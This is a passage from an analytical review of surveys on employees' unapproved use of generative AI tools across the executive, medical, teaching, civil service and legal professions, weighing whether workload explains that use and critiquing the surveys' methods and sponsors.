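None of this shows what predicts unsanctioned use. Carter asked about any generative AI, so a nurse dictating to her hospital's own AI scribe and a nurse pasting notes into a personal ChatGPT account could both answer yes. A supportive supervisor may increase the first kind of use and reduce the second. The model also had no measure of workload, such as hours, patients per nurse or overtime. This is a significant gap because Van der Veen and colleagues found that patients per nurse made a large difference to barcode workarounds.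 The nurses also came from a paid online panel, which may overrepresent people who are comfortable with technology.

Huang has proposed a more direct test of rule-breaking. The experiment would vary how strongly participants identify with the organisation and whether their task is "intellective", meaning roughly that it has a correct answer, or a matter of preference. Huang expects people who break the rules for their employer's benefit to feel both proud and guilty. There are no results yet, and the experiment may reveal little about the effects of workload, because all participants would respond to scenarios in which resources are short, with no comparison group that has plenty of time.

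Researchers have looked more closely at whether employees have decent approved tools. Liu, Shan and colleagues (2026) surveyed 340 full-time employees for *Corporate AI Inadequacy and Employee Shadow Generative AI Usage* and found that inadequate company AI had two opposing effects on unauthorised use.

### Senior staff use unapproved tools more

In TrustedTech's survey, 65% of senior decision-makers used unapproved tools, compared with 31% of employees below that level. Among top executives, the figure was 73%. This is the reverse of the pattern we would expect if shadow AI were mainly due to overworked junior staff taking shortcuts. Lagonsin (2026), in *UK senior leaders more likely to use Shadow AI tools*, gives the British figures as 62% and 31%.

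The twofold gap rests on this one survey. TrustedTech describes use as rising "almost perfectly" with seniority, but 36% of entry-level staff used unapproved tools, compared with 31% of everyone below decision-maker level, so some grade between entry level and decision-maker must have a lower rate than entry level. The overall figure of 48% is also halfway between the 65% for decision-makers and the 31% for everyone else, as it would be if half the sample were decision-makers, which is true of few workplaces. If one employee in five were a decision-maker, the same rates would give an overall figure of about 38%.

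Still, other surveys have similar findings. The Journal of Accountancy reports one in which 93% of executives and senior managers used shadow AI. In BlackFog's survey, 69% of presidents and C-level executives valued speed over privacy or security, compared with 37% of people in administrative roles. In Carter's study, charge nurses had about twice the odds of bedside nurses of using AI at work, and managers had 1.8 times the odds, after adjustment for experience, training and other factors. BlackFog's result is about attitudes and Carter's covers any AI use, approved or not, so both are supporting evidence at best.

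Senior people may use unapproved AI tools more because they use AI more in general, which gives them more chances to use the wrong tool. They spend more of the day reading and writing documents, and 78% of decision-makers in TrustedTech's survey felt confident using AI, compared with 43% of other staff, according to Help Net Security's *Turns out the C-suite loves shadow AI*. This probably explains some of the gap but not all of it. The Melbourne researchers adjusted for how often people used AI and still found that those with higher household incomes were more likely to break AI policies, though the effect was fairly small and income is only a rough stand-in for rank. They also found more complacent and inappropriate use among employees under 35, who are mostly not executives.

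Authority is another explanation. A director who helped write the policy may feel entitled to make exceptions to it, and she may be right if she would have been the one to approve the tool. In PagerDuty's survey, 81% of office workers believed that leaders had different rules on AI or had the rules applied to them differently, as did 78% of senior leaders. Leaders may also pass this attitude on to their staff. TechRadar's *Many workers are using unapproved AI tools at work* reports a survey in which 57% of the people using unapproved tools had direct managers who supported it. For those employees, "unapproved" means that the IT department hasn't approved the tool, although their own manager has.

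The finding counts against the idea that pressure falls hardest on junior staff, who respond by breaking the rules, while their managers don't need to because they have more power over their own time. It doesn't rule out workload as a cause, though. Directors can have too much to do, and, as in the nurse's calculation earlier, an hour of their time may be worth a lot to them. None of these surveys compared busy and less busy people at the same level, so overloaded directors may use unapproved tools more than less busy ones.

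Some executives gave reasons for using unapproved AI that had nothing to do with working hours. Among the decision-makers surveyed by TrustedTech who used shadow AI, 24% worried that it could affect their careers if their organisation saw how often they used AI. Another 23% feared that it would raise doubts about their abilities. They were also more likely than other staff to think that their employer monitored AI use (42%, compared with 23%). If the risk of getting caught were the main deterrent, they should have used unapproved tools less than other staff. Perhaps they expected a mild reaction if somebody noticed, or thought that only their personal accounts would go unchecked.

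## Surveys of clinicians and teachers

Workload is a more plausible cause of unapproved AI use among doctors and teachers than among executives. According to RAND's *Teachers' Stress, Burnout Continue to Outpace Those of Other Working Adults* (2026), 55% of American public school teachers often feel stressed by their jobs, compared with 34% of similar working adults. Walton Family Foundation and Gallup (2025) found that American teachers worked an average of 50 hours a week. Surveys have asked both professions which tasks they give to AI, so we can guess what data they disclose. Researchers have rarely compared the busiest people in a profession with the least busy.

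### British GPs

Charlotte Blease of Uppsala University leads a yearly survey of about 1,000 British general practitioners (GPs, or family doctors). In January 2025, 25% of the 1,005 GPs surveyed had used generative AI in their clinical work, up from 20% a year earlier (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2025, *General practitioners’ adoption of generative artificial intelligence in clinical practice*). Of the 249 users, 71% had used ChatGPT, 35% had used AI to write up appointments, and 27% had asked it to suggest possible diagnoses.

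Among the users, 71% said the tools reduced their work burden. This shows that AI helped them, but not that overwork led them to try it. A GP who tried ChatGPT out of curiosity and found that it wrote decent referral letters would give the same answer as one who was overloaded with paperwork. Blease said in Uppsala University's *One in Four UK GPs Now Using Generative AI in Clinical Practice* (2025) that doctors use these systems "because they help", and her survey doesn't support a much stronger claim.

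In the previous 12 months, 85% of GPs had received no encouragement from their employer to use generative AI, 95% had received no training in it, and only 3% said their employer had forbidden it. The survey asked about encouragement and prohibition separately, but the totals imply that at least 75% of GPs answered no to both. For most GPs, using ChatGPT was therefore neither approved nor forbidden. The answers are somewhat hard to interpret because 44% of respondents were partners or principals, who usually co-own their practice and don't have an employer in the ordinary sense.

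GPs whose employers had forbidden AI were more likely to have used it than those whose employers had not. Blease and her colleagues published only the test statistic for this comparison, which implies that roughly 15 of the 35 GPs with a ban had used AI, compared with about a quarter of the others. This is weak evidence that bans fail, because the survey asked whether GPs had ever used AI, and some of the 15 may have stopped when the ban began. Doctors who use AI are also more likely to find out whether their employer allows it.

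Blease, Garcia Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Generative artificial intelligence adoption and the future of the primary care profession*, surveyed 1,004 GPs in January 2026 and found that 52% had used generative AI in clinical practice, double the share a year earlier. Among users, 70% said it reduced their work, almost the same share as before. Part of the growth came from AI scribes, which many practices supply. The number of respondents using Heidi, the scribe that Health New Zealand also endorses, rose from 44 to 242. The number using ChatGPT also doubled, from 176 to 351.

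The 2026 paper describes this pattern as doctors coping with workload pressure by using consumer tools before their employers approve them. That may be right, but the survey did not measure how busy the doctors were, and the paper gives no new figures on employers' rules. Both samples came from a website for doctors that offered a £7.50 voucher for taking part, and its users may be keener on technology than other doctors.

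### Tools that GPs find for themselves

The name of a tool doesn't show who supplied it. Nuffield Trust's *How are GPs using AI?*, a report by a British health think tank and the Royal College of General Practitioners, handled this better by asking 2,108 GPs in 2025 where their tools came from. Of these, 13% used only tools supplied by their practice, 11% used only tools they had obtained independently, and 4% used both. So 15% of GPs, more than half of those who used AI, had obtained at least some of their tools themselves.

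This is probably the best British estimate of unapproved use by doctors, but it isn't exact. A practice may approve a tool that one of its doctors found, and a doctor may misuse a tool that the practice supplied. Local rules also vary. GPs in the focus groups said that some integrated care boards, which plan and fund NHS care in an area of England, forbid all AI use while others encourage practices to experiment.

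The focus groups also provide some of the best evidence that these doctors are overloaded. Fisher (2025), a GP and a director at the Nuffield Trust, reports in *AI* that GPs used the time they saved to go home earlier, reduce burnout and see their families. One senior GP quoted in the Royal College of General Practitioners' *Over 1 in 4 GPs use AI at work* (2025) estimated that a scribe saved about an hour of administration a day. People who use a saved hour to cut their overtime were probably working too much before. Still, the focus groups were small and discussed practice-supplied scribes as well as ChatGPT, so they can't show that overload leads doctors to use unapproved tools in particular.

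Other details make workload less likely to be the main explanation. Men were nearly twice as likely as women to use tools they had obtained themselves (15% and 8%), as were GPs under 35 compared with those aged 55 or over (also 15% and 8%). It seems unlikely that workload differs that much by sex or age. GPs in deprived areas were also less likely to use AI than those in affluent areas (27% and 35%), but much of that gap came from practices in poorer areas supplying fewer tools.

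### Psychotherapists

Psychotherapists handle some of the most sensitive information in medicine, and many use consumer chatbots. For *Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals*, Blease, Hagström and colleagues (2026) surveyed 766 professionals in 30 countries, more than half of them in Germany, between January and March 2026. About 55% had used generative AI in their practice. Of these, 85% had used ChatGPT and 83% said AI had reduced their work burden. Only 8% of all respondents said their employer or professional organisation had forbidden generative AI, and 81% had received no training on it in the previous year.

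The most common use was help with planning treatment (42% of users), slightly ahead of administration (41%). Session notes came fifth at 31%, so therapists may not have been using AI only to reduce paperwork. Those who work alone may also want to discuss difficult cases. Consistent with this, rural therapists, who may have fewer colleagues nearby, had higher odds of using AI than those in towns and cities. However, the rural group was small, and the overall effect of location was not statistically significant after adjusting for age.

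The researchers did not ask whether therapists had entered anything that could identify a client, or whether they had used a personal or an institutional account. A therapist who asked for a general plan for treating panic attacks, disclosing nothing, would count as a user just like one who disclosed a great deal by pasting in six months of session notes.

### Reasons given by hospital staff

In December 2025, Wolters Kluwer, a company that publishes medical reference software, commissioned a survey of 518 staff at hospitals and health systems, about half of them care providers and half administrators. *Shadow AI* (2026) reports that 17% had used an unauthorised AI tool. Of the providers who had used one, 45% gave a faster workflow as their main reason, 26% gave curiosity or experimentation, and 24% said the tool worked better than the approved ones.

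These percentages are based on very few people. If 17% of 256 providers had used an unauthorised tool, that is about 44 people, of whom around 20 (45%) mentioned speed and about a dozen (26%) mentioned curiosity. A handful of different answers could have made the two reasons almost equally common. According to Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, administrators were more likely than providers to mention a faster workflow (over 50%) and less likely to mention curiosity (10%). If long shifts with patients drove people to these tools, we might expect providers to mention speed more often than administrators.

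Wolters Kluwer, the survey's sponsor, has a commercial interest because it sells an AI tool for clinical decisions. In its report on the survey, its chief executive advises clinicians to use only purpose-built systems, and the report ends by advertising the tool. Its chief technology officer also blames burnout and staff shortages for the growth of shadow AI, but the survey's published reasons don't include either. Wanting a faster workflow doesn't by itself show that clinicians are overloaded.

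The 17% is lower than most figures from surveys of whole workforces. Hospital staff may be more careful, since they have strict privacy rules and patients who could be harmed. They may also be less willing to admit using unauthorised tools. A further 40% said they had come across such tools at work but had not used them, though some of these respondents probably had.

### Swedish physicians and what they wanted from ChatGPT

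Petersson and colleagues provide more detail about what doctors do with unapproved tools. A polling company invited 557 Swedish physicians who used AI at work to answer an online questionnaire, and 357 completed it in December 2023 and January 2024, for about $148 each. They wrote free-text answers to questions such as how AI had changed their tasks and what had influenced their decision to use it. The researchers hadn't planned to study unapproved tools, but while sorting the answers they noticed that physicians were describing tools no hospital had procured, mainly ChatGPT on personal accounts, and restarted the analysis to focus on them.

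Physicians used the tools for four purposes: clinical work, administration, keeping up with research, and curiosity. Clinical uses included asking for possible diagnoses when symptoms were hard to interpret or a condition was rare. One physician entered information from complex radiology reports into a chatbot and had it write letters that patients could understand. This probably improved the letters, but it also sent details from the reports to an outside company.

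Most of the answers the researchers quote are about knowledge or communication, such as a rare disease, an uncertain diagnosis, or how to explain something to a patient. Few are about saving time. The researchers also list reduced workload among the benefits physicians described, and they conclude that shadow AI mainly makes up for the lack of approved and accessible AI in hospitals. Some physicians said they had little time to learn how and when to use AI, so a heavy workload may both give doctors a reason to use chatbots and keep them from starting.

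The study can't show how common any of this was. Only physicians who already used AI could take part, so there were no non-users to compare them with. The question was open-ended, so a physician who didn't mention curiosity may still have been curious. The answers are also dated, since they were given before hospitals began buying AI scribes in large numbers.

### When the hospital has no rule but the law does

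Petersson and colleagues argue that a doctor in the European Union who uses ChatGPT for a diagnosis is using an unauthorised tool, even if her hospital has never mentioned AI. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, software intended for diagnosing, predicting, monitoring or treating disease counts as a medical device. Before doctors can use a medical device on patients, its manufacturer must put it through a conformity assessment, which checks whether it meets the legal requirements. Products that pass carry the CE mark. General-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT have not gone through this assessment for clinical use, and the lack of a hospital policy doesn't change that. A Swedish doctor whose hospital has no AI policy may therefore wrongly think that no rule applies.

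I'd expect some lawyers to dispute this.

The regulation defines a device by the purpose its manufacturer intends, so a chatbot that its maker never offers for diagnosis may not be a medical device. A doctor who used it for diagnosis would then be using an ordinary product for a purpose nobody has assessed, which is risky but less clearly a breach of device law. Petersson and colleagues treat clinical use as falling most directly under the regulation, and administration, research and experimenting as mainly matters for the hospital's own rules.

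Britain leaves more to the doctor. Blease and colleagues explained in a 2025 paper that the British regulator would probably require registration if a developer claimed its AI product was suitable for medical use, but that most developers of general chatbots make no such claim. The General Medical Council, which licenses doctors, tells them to use their professional judgement in applying its existing guidance, so a GP whose practice has no policy has to decide for herself.

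### What teachers use AI for

Teachers have taken up AI at least as quickly as doctors. *Teachers Say Lack of AI Guidance Is a Major Problem* (Langreo, 2026), an article in the American newspaper Education Week, reports that 61% of teachers used AI tools at least a little in July 2025, up from 34% in December 2023. In Britain, the polling company YouGov surveyed 1,033 teachers in June 2026 for Bett, an education technology exhibition. According to Schools Week, eight in ten used AI for work and four in ten used it every week, double the previous year's figure.

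*From novelty to normal* (Wespieser, 2026) gives a higher estimate of weekly use. It draws on Teacher Tapp, an app that asks more than 10,000 teachers in England three questions a day, and reports that a majority were using AI weekly by autumn 2025. Teachers who answer questions on an app every day may be more comfortable with technology than other teachers, and weighting the sample by age and region doesn't correct for that.

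Teachers who use AI do so mostly for preparation and paperwork. Among Teacher Tapp's AI users, 54% had used it for lesson planning, 50% for quizzes, 41% for letters to parents and 39% for school reports. Only 11% had used it while teaching a lesson. These figures include anyone who had ever used AI for the task, so they overstate how much teachers depend on it. When Teacher Tapp asked about the most recent lesson, 14% of teachers had used AI to plan it, nearly all for only part of the plan.

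None of the teacher surveys covered here measures unsanctioned use. Most teachers rely on general tools such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Copilot. Wespieser points out that many schools already have AI in the Microsoft or Google software they pay for, so a teacher who says she uses Copilot could be using the school's licence or her own account at home.

### Guidance, stress and guilt

*Most Teachers Receive No Formal Guidance on AI Use* (Ash and Senseman, 2026) reports a Gallup survey of 2,069 American public school teachers, conducted in February and March 2026. Of these teachers, 18% had received formal guidance on using AI for at least one of ten tasks, 48% had received only informal guidance, such as a conversation or a shared understanding, and 34% had received none. The guidance teachers did receive usually neither encouraged nor discouraged AI use.

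Schools discouraged AI most often for grading, but only 10% of teachers who had guidance on grading said it discouraged AI use. Since 58% of all teachers had no such guidance, this comes to about 4% of teachers. So very few teachers could be breaking an explicit rule when they mark essays with a chatbot, and far more are doing so without any guidance.

British schools have somewhat more rules on AI, but teachers don't know them well. In the 2026 YouGov survey, reported by Bett Brasil, 33% of teachers thought their school had a policy on staff use of AI, 48% thought it had none, and 19% weren't sure. In schools with rules, only 18% of teachers said they understood them well.

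A lack of rules can also discourage use. An English teacher in Illinois told Langreo that some colleagues avoid experimenting because they don't know what is acceptable. His school was waiting for guidance from the state before writing a policy. Carter's nurses also held back when they were unsure about the policy.

The most direct evidence on stress is a survey by Teachers Pay Teachers (TPT), a website where teachers buy and sell classroom materials. Kelly reports in *80% of Teachers Are Using AI Tools in the Classroom* that TPT surveyed 11,500 teachers, administrators and support staff around the world. Sixty per cent described the stress of their workload as high or critical, and those with high stress were more likely to use AI. One Californian teacher, at a school with few resources and no clear curriculum, said that "the demand is so intense I had to turn to it" to plan her lessons.

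TPT compared stressed people with less stressed people, which hardly any of the other surveys did. However, Kelly gives no figure for the gap, so it could be large or trivial. The direction of cause is also uncertain, because learning a new tool can be stressful. New teachers and teachers with a new subject might be both more stressed and more willing to try AI. TPT also has a commercial interest, but unlike most sponsors it benefits from doubts about AI, because its sellers compete with chatbots. It emphasised that 93% of educators don't think AI alone can meet their needs.

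In the 2025 YouGov survey for Bett, 44% of teachers felt they were "not doing their job properly" when they used AI for core teaching tasks, according to Tes' *Teachers fear looking like ‘cheats’ by using AI* (2025). In 2026, 45% said that doing so would make them feel as if they were cheating. Weekly use doubled between the two surveys while this discomfort barely changed, so guilt doesn't seem to have held many teachers back. For many, the guilt can't be about breaking a rule, since 48% said in 2026 that their school had no policy on staff use. Teachers can feel that they ought to write their own worksheets even when their head teacher is happy for them to use a chatbot.

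### Tasks, data and rules compared

| Profession | Tasks that users most often hand over | Data they would probably need to enter | Rules and encouragement |
|---|---|---|---|
| British GPs | Letters (51%), notes during the consultation (41%), referrals (31%) | Symptoms, diagnoses, medicines | 3% said their employer forbade AI, 11% said it encouraged AI (2025) |
| Psychotherapists in 30 countries | Treatment planning (42%), administration (41%), information for clients (40%) | A client's history and state of mind, or nothing if the question is general | 8% said AI was forbidden, 18% said it was encouraged |
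| Teachers | Lesson plans (54%), quizzes (50%), test materials (45%), in England | Usually none | 33% of British teachers reported a school policy, 18% of American teachers had formal guidance |

The third column is inferred from the tasks, because these surveys didn't ask what people typed in. It suggests that similar rates of use can carry very different disclosure risks. A teacher can create a quiz on photosynthesis without entering personal information, but a referral letter has to include the patient's symptoms. Teachers sometimes enter sensitive information too. Some teachers surveyed by Teacher Tapp used AI to draft targets for education, health and care plans, the legal documents that set out support for children in England with special needs. Reports and letters to parents may also include a child's name, grades or behaviour.

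Unchecked AI output is a risk in both professions. A pupil may spot a wrong answer in a quiz within minutes, but a GP who misses a wrong dose in a letter may not find out until the patient is ill. Among teachers in England who had never used AI, 35% thought it wouldn't save time because they would have to check the output.

The figures on rules are harder to compare because researchers asked the clinicians whether their employer had encouraged or forbidden AI, but asked the teachers whether a policy or guidance existed. A GP whose practice has a careful policy that permits AI but doesn't promote it could answer no to both questions. In the surveys of both groups, outright bans are rare, at least as far as the staff know.

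### How far workload explains the use

Use of generative AI has grown so quickly that workload is unlikely to be the main explanation. The share of British GPs using it doubled in a year, as did weekly use among British teachers, but their workloads almost certainly did not. Among American teachers, RAND found that frequent job stress fell from 62% in 2025 to 55% in 2026. The tools became better and more familiar, and colleagues presumably showed each other how to use them. Workload could still help to explain who took them up first, or who uses them outside working hours.

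In the 2026 survey, 67% of GPs aged 35 or under had used AI, compared with 36% of those aged 56 or over. Younger users were also more likely to say it had reduced their work (83% of those aged 35 or under). Familiarity with technology probably explains more of these age differences than caseload does.

Among GPs who used AI, 47% of locums, who fill in temporarily at other doctors' practices, had used it for possible diagnoses, compared with 21% of partners. Partners were more likely to use it for letters. They have a practice to run and a lot of correspondence, which fits the workload explanation fairly well. Locums may not know the patients or have a trusted colleague nearby, so their use looks more like that of the Swedish physicians who asked ChatGPT for a second opinion. Only 66 of the AI users were locums, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

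For teachers, the link with workload is more direct but still unmeasured. They hand over to AI the preparation and paperwork that fill their evenings, and half of the British teachers who use AI say it has eased their workload, according to Government Technology's *Third of teachers say AI has not reduced their hours*. A lack of teaching materials may matter as much as a lack of time. The Californian teacher had a new subject, an intense workload and no clear curriculum. Good ready-made lessons might have done as much as a lighter timetable to keep her from using the chatbot.

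## Surveys of lawyers, judges and civil servants

Researchers have asked lawyers, judges and civil servants a lot about their AI tools and rules, but very little about their workload. Only one of the surveys covered here directly links unapproved use to workload. Its sample was 100 legal practitioners, and its sponsor sells software to law firms.

### Civil servants in ten countries

Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption Index 2026* (2026) compares how well governments in ten countries support their staff in using AI. Google sponsored the index, whose recommendations to governments include buying more cloud AI. According to Public First's *Methodology*, the firm surveyed 3,335 public sector workers online in November and December 2025, about 300 in each country. They came from panels whose members earn small sums for answering surveys.

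Overall, 74% of respondents used AI. Guidance varied a lot between countries. In Singapore, 73% were clear about what they could use AI for, and 79% understood which data they could share. Public First's *Public Sector AI Adoption*, a factsheet on the 345 British respondents, reports that about two in five were unsure what their employer allowed and 46% said leaders gave no clear guidance.

Public First gave people an "enablement" score to compare their access to approved tools and technical support. Among enthusiastic AI users in low-enablement workplaces, 64% used personal logins and 70% used AI for work without their manager knowing. These figures cover only that group, so the shares among all officials could be far lower.

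The scoring also makes the result partly circular. Public First's description of enablement includes whether people use workplace tools instead of personal ones, so logging in to a personal account may itself lower someone's score. We would then expect many personal logins among low scorers even if better tools made no difference. The scores also come from each person's own answers, so a "low-enablement workplace" means a worker who reported poor support.

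A lack of official tools also stops some people from using AI at work. In low-enablement workplaces, a third of those who used AI in their personal lives never used it for their job.

It is not always clear who has approved a tool. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* points out that a chatbot subscription costs $20 or $30 a month, so an American state official can buy several for a team without spending enough for procurement staff to notice. The team would then have tools that their director had paid for but nobody had checked for security.

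### Canada, New Zealand and Britain

In summer 2025, KPMG surveyed 349 Canadian public servants, targeting leaders and senior professionals. It found that 48% used AI at work. Half of these users used only public tools, 33% used only tools from their employer, and 17% used both. So about a quarter of all respondents used only public tools, and about a third used them at least sometimes. Public tools aren't necessarily unapproved, since a department may let staff use ChatGPT to summarise a published report.

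Among the Canadians who didn't use AI, 12% said their employer prohibited it, which is about 6% of the whole sample. KPMG reported this figure only for non-users, so it doesn't show how many people use AI despite a ban.

New Zealand's evidence comes from a union survey and a government census, both in early 2025. In the Public Service Association's *Worker involvement critical in developing AI for the good of Aotearoa* (2025), 45% of respondents said they used AI at work. Of the users, 94% had started on their own initiative and only 12% had received training. The NZ Herald reports that the union surveyed 900 members and that 58% said nobody had told them what they couldn't upload to public AI platforms. Many of these workers probably had no policy to follow, so starting on their own initiative doesn't necessarily mean they broke a rule.

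The Public Service Commission's census is much larger and more representative than the union's survey, with responses from 44,737 of 65,356 public servants. The *Public Service Census System Report* (2025) found that 33% had ever used AI for work and 14% used it regularly. The union's figure is probably higher because people interested in AI were more likely to answer a survey about it.

The census also asked about workload. The Public Service Association's *Public Service Census highlights low pay and high workloads* (2025) reports that 23% described their workload as well above capacity and 42% as slightly above. The Commission could therefore test whether overloaded officials use AI more, perhaps even by comparing people at the same grade in the same agency. The overall percentages don't show this, and even a strong link would not be specific to unapproved tools, because it would cover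 all AI use.

There is little evidence for the claim that British officials use ChatGPT on their personal phones. Bowie (2026), in *What opportunities does AI present for the civil service?*, attributes it to a pseudonymous senior official who has run AI programmes in several departments. The official said many civil servants do this despite the government's efforts to keep sensitive material in its own systems. He is well placed to know, but he gave no figure and did not say why they do it.

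Surveys show that British civil servants have uneven access to AI tools and receive mixed messages about using them. *Civil servants should be more involved in shaping AI adoption, report says* (Markson, 2026) describes a survey of 2,067 civil servants for the FDA, the union for senior officials. One respondent's department had refused a tool that other departments had licensed. According to Bowie, a participant in the related focus groups recalled that senior staff first said "Do not use" and didn't clearly communicate the later change. An official who uses ChatGPT on her phone may think, perhaps correctly, that the ban has lapsed.

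*People Survey 2025* (Dunton, 2026) reports that the government's staff survey included two questions on AI, one about time saved and the other about how much people expected AI to change their jobs. Neither covered the use of unapproved tools.

### Deadlines and weak official tools

Interviews give better evidence on time pressure. Mikalef, Medaglia and colleagues interviewed 31 people for a 2026 report by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The interviewees worked with eight public administrations, including Copenhagen's city government and Italy's social security institute. They found AI especially valuable for getting through long documents under strict deadlines.

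Staff also described switching between official and commercial tools, often because the official ones could do less. Those whose employer provided no AI tools relied on personal accounts. Many set their own limits, using AI mainly for low-risk tasks and taking more care with sensitive ones.

Officials may therefore turn to AI because of deadlines, and to ChatGPT in particular because their official tool is weak or missing. This would fit the Swedish physicians, who also lacked approved tools. But the interviewees had experience of AI projects, so they were probably keener on AI than most officials. The researchers also didn't count how many people used personal accounts.

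### Unapproved tools in law

The Thomson Reuters survey behind Butler's overall figure of 34% covered 1,816 people in 62 countries (LawSites, *Thomson Reuters Future of Professionals Report Warns of Widening Gap*, 2026). *Corporate Inaction on AI Casts a Long Shadow* (Zimick, 2026) gives 36% for people in corporate tax, legal and compliance jobs. *AI Adoption Often Slow + Chaotic, TR Survey Finds* (Artificial Lawyer, 2026) gives 41% for professionals who thought their organisation was moving too slowly on AI. These professionals may be impatient because they have too much work, or because they like AI.

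Many lawyers use general chatbots at firms without a policy. 8am (2026), a legal software company, found that 69% of legal professionals used general-purpose AI tools for work, up from 31% a year earlier. LawSites' *AI Adoption Among Legal Professionals Has More Than Doubled in a Year* (2026) reports that the survey covered more than 1,300 people in autumn 2025. 8am also found that 43% said their firm had no formal AI policy and no plans to write one, and only 34% reported firm-wide adoption of AI designed for legal work.

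One British survey directly connects unapproved AI use with workload. Censuswide polled 100 law firm leaders and 100 practitioners in April 2026 for Access Legal's *Unapproved AI use in UK law firms exposed after landmark ruling* (2026), and found that 59% of practitioners had used unapproved AI applications for client work. Access Legal also says that 71% of paralegals and 57% of solicitors used unapproved AI "to keep up with workload demands".

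The percentages make the second finding doubtful. If some people used unapproved tools out of curiosity or habit, the share who used them because of workload should be clearly below 59%. Instead, 59% falls between the figures for solicitors and paralegals, as it would if all three came from one question. For example, leaving aside the legal executives also in the sample, 49 of 86 solicitors and 10 of 14 paralegals would give these percentages.

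The survey question may have mentioned workload, so that anyone admitting to unapproved use also had to accept that motive, or Access Legal may have added the motive afterwards. Nearly every user may really have blamed workload, but that would be unusual. In Wolters Kluwer's survey, fewer than half of the care providers who had used unauthorised tools gave even a faster workflow as their main reason.

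Legal IT Professionals' *Nearly 80% of legal professionals say they'd benefit from AI at work* reports that in an earlier Access Legal poll, 61% of legal professionals who used AI named reduced workloads as a benefit. Like the British GPs' similar answers, these don't show why respondents started using AI.

### Small and large firms

The term "unsanctioned use" hardly applies to a solo lawyer, because she approves her own tools. Her duties to clients still limit what she can enter into ChatGPT. A junior lawyer at a firm of 500 needs someone else's permission to use it.

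Large firms can usually afford contracts for legal AI platforms, and they employ paralegals and librarians who take on routine work. Small firms often have neither. If a lack of support pushes lawyers towards chatbots, we might expect more AI use in small firms.

8am's *AI for Solo & Small Law Firms* (2026) reports that 69% of people at solo practices and firms with two to five lawyers used AI, the same as the overall rate and lower than at larger firms. The small-firm and overall rates probably match because small firms supplied most of the respondents or because mid-sized firms used AI less. These figures cover any AI tool, including the approved platforms that large firms buy, so lawyers at small firms could use AI slightly less overall and still use personal chatbot accounts much more.

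Overall figures for law firms may also describe small firms better than large ones. In a Thomson Reuters survey reported by The Daily Record (2026), 45% of law firm respondents worked at firms with one to ten lawyers and 19% at firms with 180 or more.

The North Carolina Bar Association's *By The Numbers* (2026) compares surveys by Thomson Reuters and the legal software companies 8am and Clio. It found high AI adoption among solo and small firms, which had been slower to change how they operate. The lack of an AI policy could matter a good deal in a firm of five, where a paralegal may not know whether the partners would object to a tool, but it matters less in a firm of one, whose owner knows which tools she uses.

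### Billing and deadlines

Many law firms charge by the hour, which complicates the idea that lawyers use AI to save time. A lawyer who finishes a memo in one hour instead of three has two fewer hours to bill. Saving time helps her mainly if she has other work waiting or wants to go home. On a fixed fee, she earns the same amount for less work, even in a quiet week.

In-house lawyers, who work for a single company, usually don't bill by the hour. In Law360's *What Attorneys Really Think About AI* (2026), 56% of them used AI at least three times a week, compared with 47% of lawyers at firms. This fits the billing explanation, but companies may also supply their lawyers with better tools. Public sector lawyers don't usually bill by the hour either, but only 43% of those in Britain used generative AI for work in August 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Public sector lawyers face an AI culture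 clash*.

None of these figures separates approved tools from unapproved ones, or lawyers facing a court deadline from those who aren't. Clio may have the data to make these distinctions. According to the Law Gazette (2026), it asked more than 500 legal professionals in Britain and Ireland about both AI governance and workload. Since 89% of respondents used AI, the more useful comparison would be between busy and less busy users of unapproved tools.

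### Federal judges

The best-designed survey in this group covers American federal judges. For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) drew a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 serving judges, with each type of court represented proportionally. In December 2025, 112 of them (22%) responded. The researchers put the margin of error at about nine percentage points, but this doesn't account for the possibility that judges interested in AI were more likely to reply.

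More than 60% of the judges had used at least one AI tool in their judicial work, but only 22% used one every week or every day. Westlaw's AI research tools were the most common (38%), followed by ChatGPT (29%), which nobody used daily. The 60% figure depends on how the researchers asked. When given a list of named tools, 38% said they never used any of them, but when asked next which tasks they used AI for, 51% said they didn't use it in their work. Fifteen judges gave contradictory answers, including three who had just reported using an AI tool weekly.

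Judges set the rules for their own chambers, the small office of law clerks and assistants who work for them. The researchers asked about these rules and invited comments.

| Policy for chambers staff | Share of 108 judges | What one judge in this group added |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted and encouraged | 7% | Only within legal research platforms, to summarise long material |
| Permitted | 26% | Staff must independently verify everything |
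| Discouraged but not formally prohibited | 18% | Allowed with special permission |
| Formally prohibited | 20% | Clerks can use AI for research in Westlaw |
| No official policy | 24% | Staff may not draft court documents with AI |

The remaining 5% had no staff. The comments show that the labels are a poor guide to what clerks may do. One judge's "formal prohibition" still allowed clerks to research cases with Westlaw's AI, while a clerk in chambers with "no official policy" could break an unwritten rule by drafting an order with ChatGPT.

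The survey doesn't measure clerks' unapproved use of AI, because the researchers asked only the judges, and a clerk who breaks a judge's rule is unlikely to tell the judge. Several judges said they didn't know whether their staff used AI. The judges' own use is also hard to classify as approved or unapproved. One judge who permitted AI said the judiciary's approved tools were "basically nil" and used Westlaw's AI tools instead.

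The researchers didn't ask about caseloads, but one judge mentioned having between 3,500 and 5,500 cases at any one time as a reason for being unlikely to spot invented cases in lawyers' filings. Others said that people without lawyers now use AI to produce long, often frivolous filings, which take up more of the court's time. AI may therefore be adding to judges' workload as well as relieving it.

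Bankruptcy judges were more likely than district judges to use AI at least weekly, but the numbers were small (ten judges, or 32%, compared with six, or 14%). Without their caseloads, it is impossible to tell whether workload contributed to the difference.

### How their duties change the risk

The law often requires citizens to give the government information, and they can't choose a different tax office if they dislike how it handles their data. Officials must also keep records and disclose them on request. Butler notes that lawmakers didn't design these rules with unapproved outside AI platforms in mind. If a citizen appeals a decision that an official drafted in a personal AI account, the department may be unable to show how the official reached it.

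*GDS's user research on AI in government* (Government Digital Service, 2025) suggests that British officials are aware of these extra responsibilities. In Canada, 94% of KPMG's respondents thought that citizens' personal information must stay in the country, yet half of the AI users relied on public tools that may process data abroad. These users may not have entered any personal information, so this isn't necessarily hypocrisy.

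Lawyers have a duty of confidentiality, and their clients usually have legal privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer from an opponent. Access Legal says a British tribunal ruled in 2026 that putting client material into a public AI tool permanently waives privilege. If so, the client can lose this protection even if no outsider reads the text. Law firm leaders also have a duty to supervise, and 68% of those Access Legal surveyed believed they had full visibility of AI use at their firm.

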